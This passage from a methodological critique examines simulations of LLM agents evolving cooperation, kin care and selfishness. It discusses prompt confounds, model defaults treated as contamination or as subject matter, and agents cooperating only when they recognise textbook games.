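Survival was compared across models only in the baseline. Kin-focused agents were the most successful type with all three models, in 6 of 8 runs with GPT-5 mini, 7 with Qwen-3.5 and 5 with Kimi-K2.5. A quirk of GPT-5 mini is therefore unlikely to explain their success there. The prompt or the training data still could, because all three models received the same kind of prompt and were probably trained on much of the same literature.

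Parts of the prompt could have encouraged some of the behaviour. The prompt defines success for every agent as having a large family at the end of the simulation. Agents also fill in a memory form about whether the hunter who killed an animal shared it fairly, whether that hunter was a free rider, and how to retaliate together with others. If agents then punish those who don't share, that is not good evidence that they would invent the practice on their own. In one run with scarce food, a reciprocal agent proposed eliminating the two selfish agents. Ziheng and colleagues describe this proposal as unscripted. The prompt doesn't call for it, but the memory form does have agents plan retaliation, and agents could read the label "selfish" on others.

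The runs with hidden types partly control for the labels. No selfish agents survived in these runs, so their failure did not depend on other agents seeing the label. To test the descriptions as well, a researcher could write several versions of each and compare which types survive.

The definition of selfishness also puts selfish agents at a disadvantage. Having a child takes 10 health points from the parent, and the child starts life with only 3, so it usually needs food from a parent. Ziheng and colleagues compare selfish agents to fish, which have many offspring and do not care for them. Selfish agents in this world also neglect their children, but they don't have enough health to produce many. A reversal test would greatly reduce the health a parent loses and make children able to feed themselves. If selfish agents still died out, the reason might be how the model plays them.

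No run included all four types without selection. Ziheng and colleagues ran populations with a single type, but these can't show how the mix of types would change without selection. Agents inherit their types exactly, which rules out bias from rewriting the types, and drift favours none of them. A shadow population with random births and deaths would still be useful for showing how often types disappear by chance when a run starts with only two agents of each.

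Even then, selection might not explain all the remaining differences. Agents that are old and healthy enough decide whether to have a child. A type could therefore spread because the model makes agents of that type reproduce more readily, rather than because they gather more food. A researcher could check for this in the logs by comparing birth rates between agents of different types with the same age and health.

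Ziheng and colleagues also note that their results broadly agree with established theories of kin selection and reciprocity. This agreement is weak confirmation, since GPT-5 mini was very probably trained on text about those theories, and its agents might reproduce the behaviour they describe.

### Are defaults contamination or part of the subject?

When a simulation is about human evolution, model defaults contaminate the results, because prehistoric people had not read modern moral philosophy or evolutionary biology. Ziheng and colleagues recommend treating their results as a source of hypotheses, not as definitive conclusions. This seems right, because a simulation can draw attention to a mechanism even if the model learned about it from a book, but evidence that the mechanism worked in human history has to come from elsewhere.

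Opinions in simulated debates can shift in the opposite direction from those in human discussions. In the simulations run by Taubenfeld and colleagues, Republican agents became more moderate when they debated other Republicans. But in a study of Labour and Conservative supporters in England, discussion among like-minded people increased polarisation.

Contamination affects human subjects too, since people change their behaviour after learning about social science. Barrie and Törnberg point to research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts in coordination games. Researchers can often recruit people who have never studied economics, but it is much harder to find a capable language model that was not trained on text about it.

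If a researcher is studying populations of AI agents, the model's default behaviour is part of the subject. Pasichnyk (2026) takes this view in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* and compares a model's training to genetic memory. The study put 16 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents in a world where they had to find food, and gave them no strategic advice. Agents made 11 and 12 trades in two runs with a low cost of living, 29 in a run with a medium cost, and 8 in a run with the highest. With so few runs, the peak at medium cost may be due to chance.

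The comparison with genes has a limit. Genes vary within a population, so selection can change which ones are common. Pasichnyk's agents all run on the same model with fixed weights, so selection can't change the default they share. Selection could change which default is common only in a population with several models, like the one Willis and colleagues simulated, where users can copy one another's choice of model.

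A model's defaults are still distinct from selection, even when a study treats them as part of its subject. Suppose a population of AI agents becomes more selfish over ten generations. If payoffs caused the change, rewarding cooperation should help. If the model makes strategies more selfish whenever it rewrites them, changing the model or the rewriting instruction would be more likely to help.

Recognition can also be a problem for research on AI agents. An agent that buys supplies for a company may face the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma without seeing a table of payoffs. If a model cooperates only when it recognises the textbook game, a simulation that uses the textbook prompt will make the agent look more cooperative than it would be when buying supplies. Researchers can reduce this risk by using prompts, tools and records from the setting where the agents will operate.
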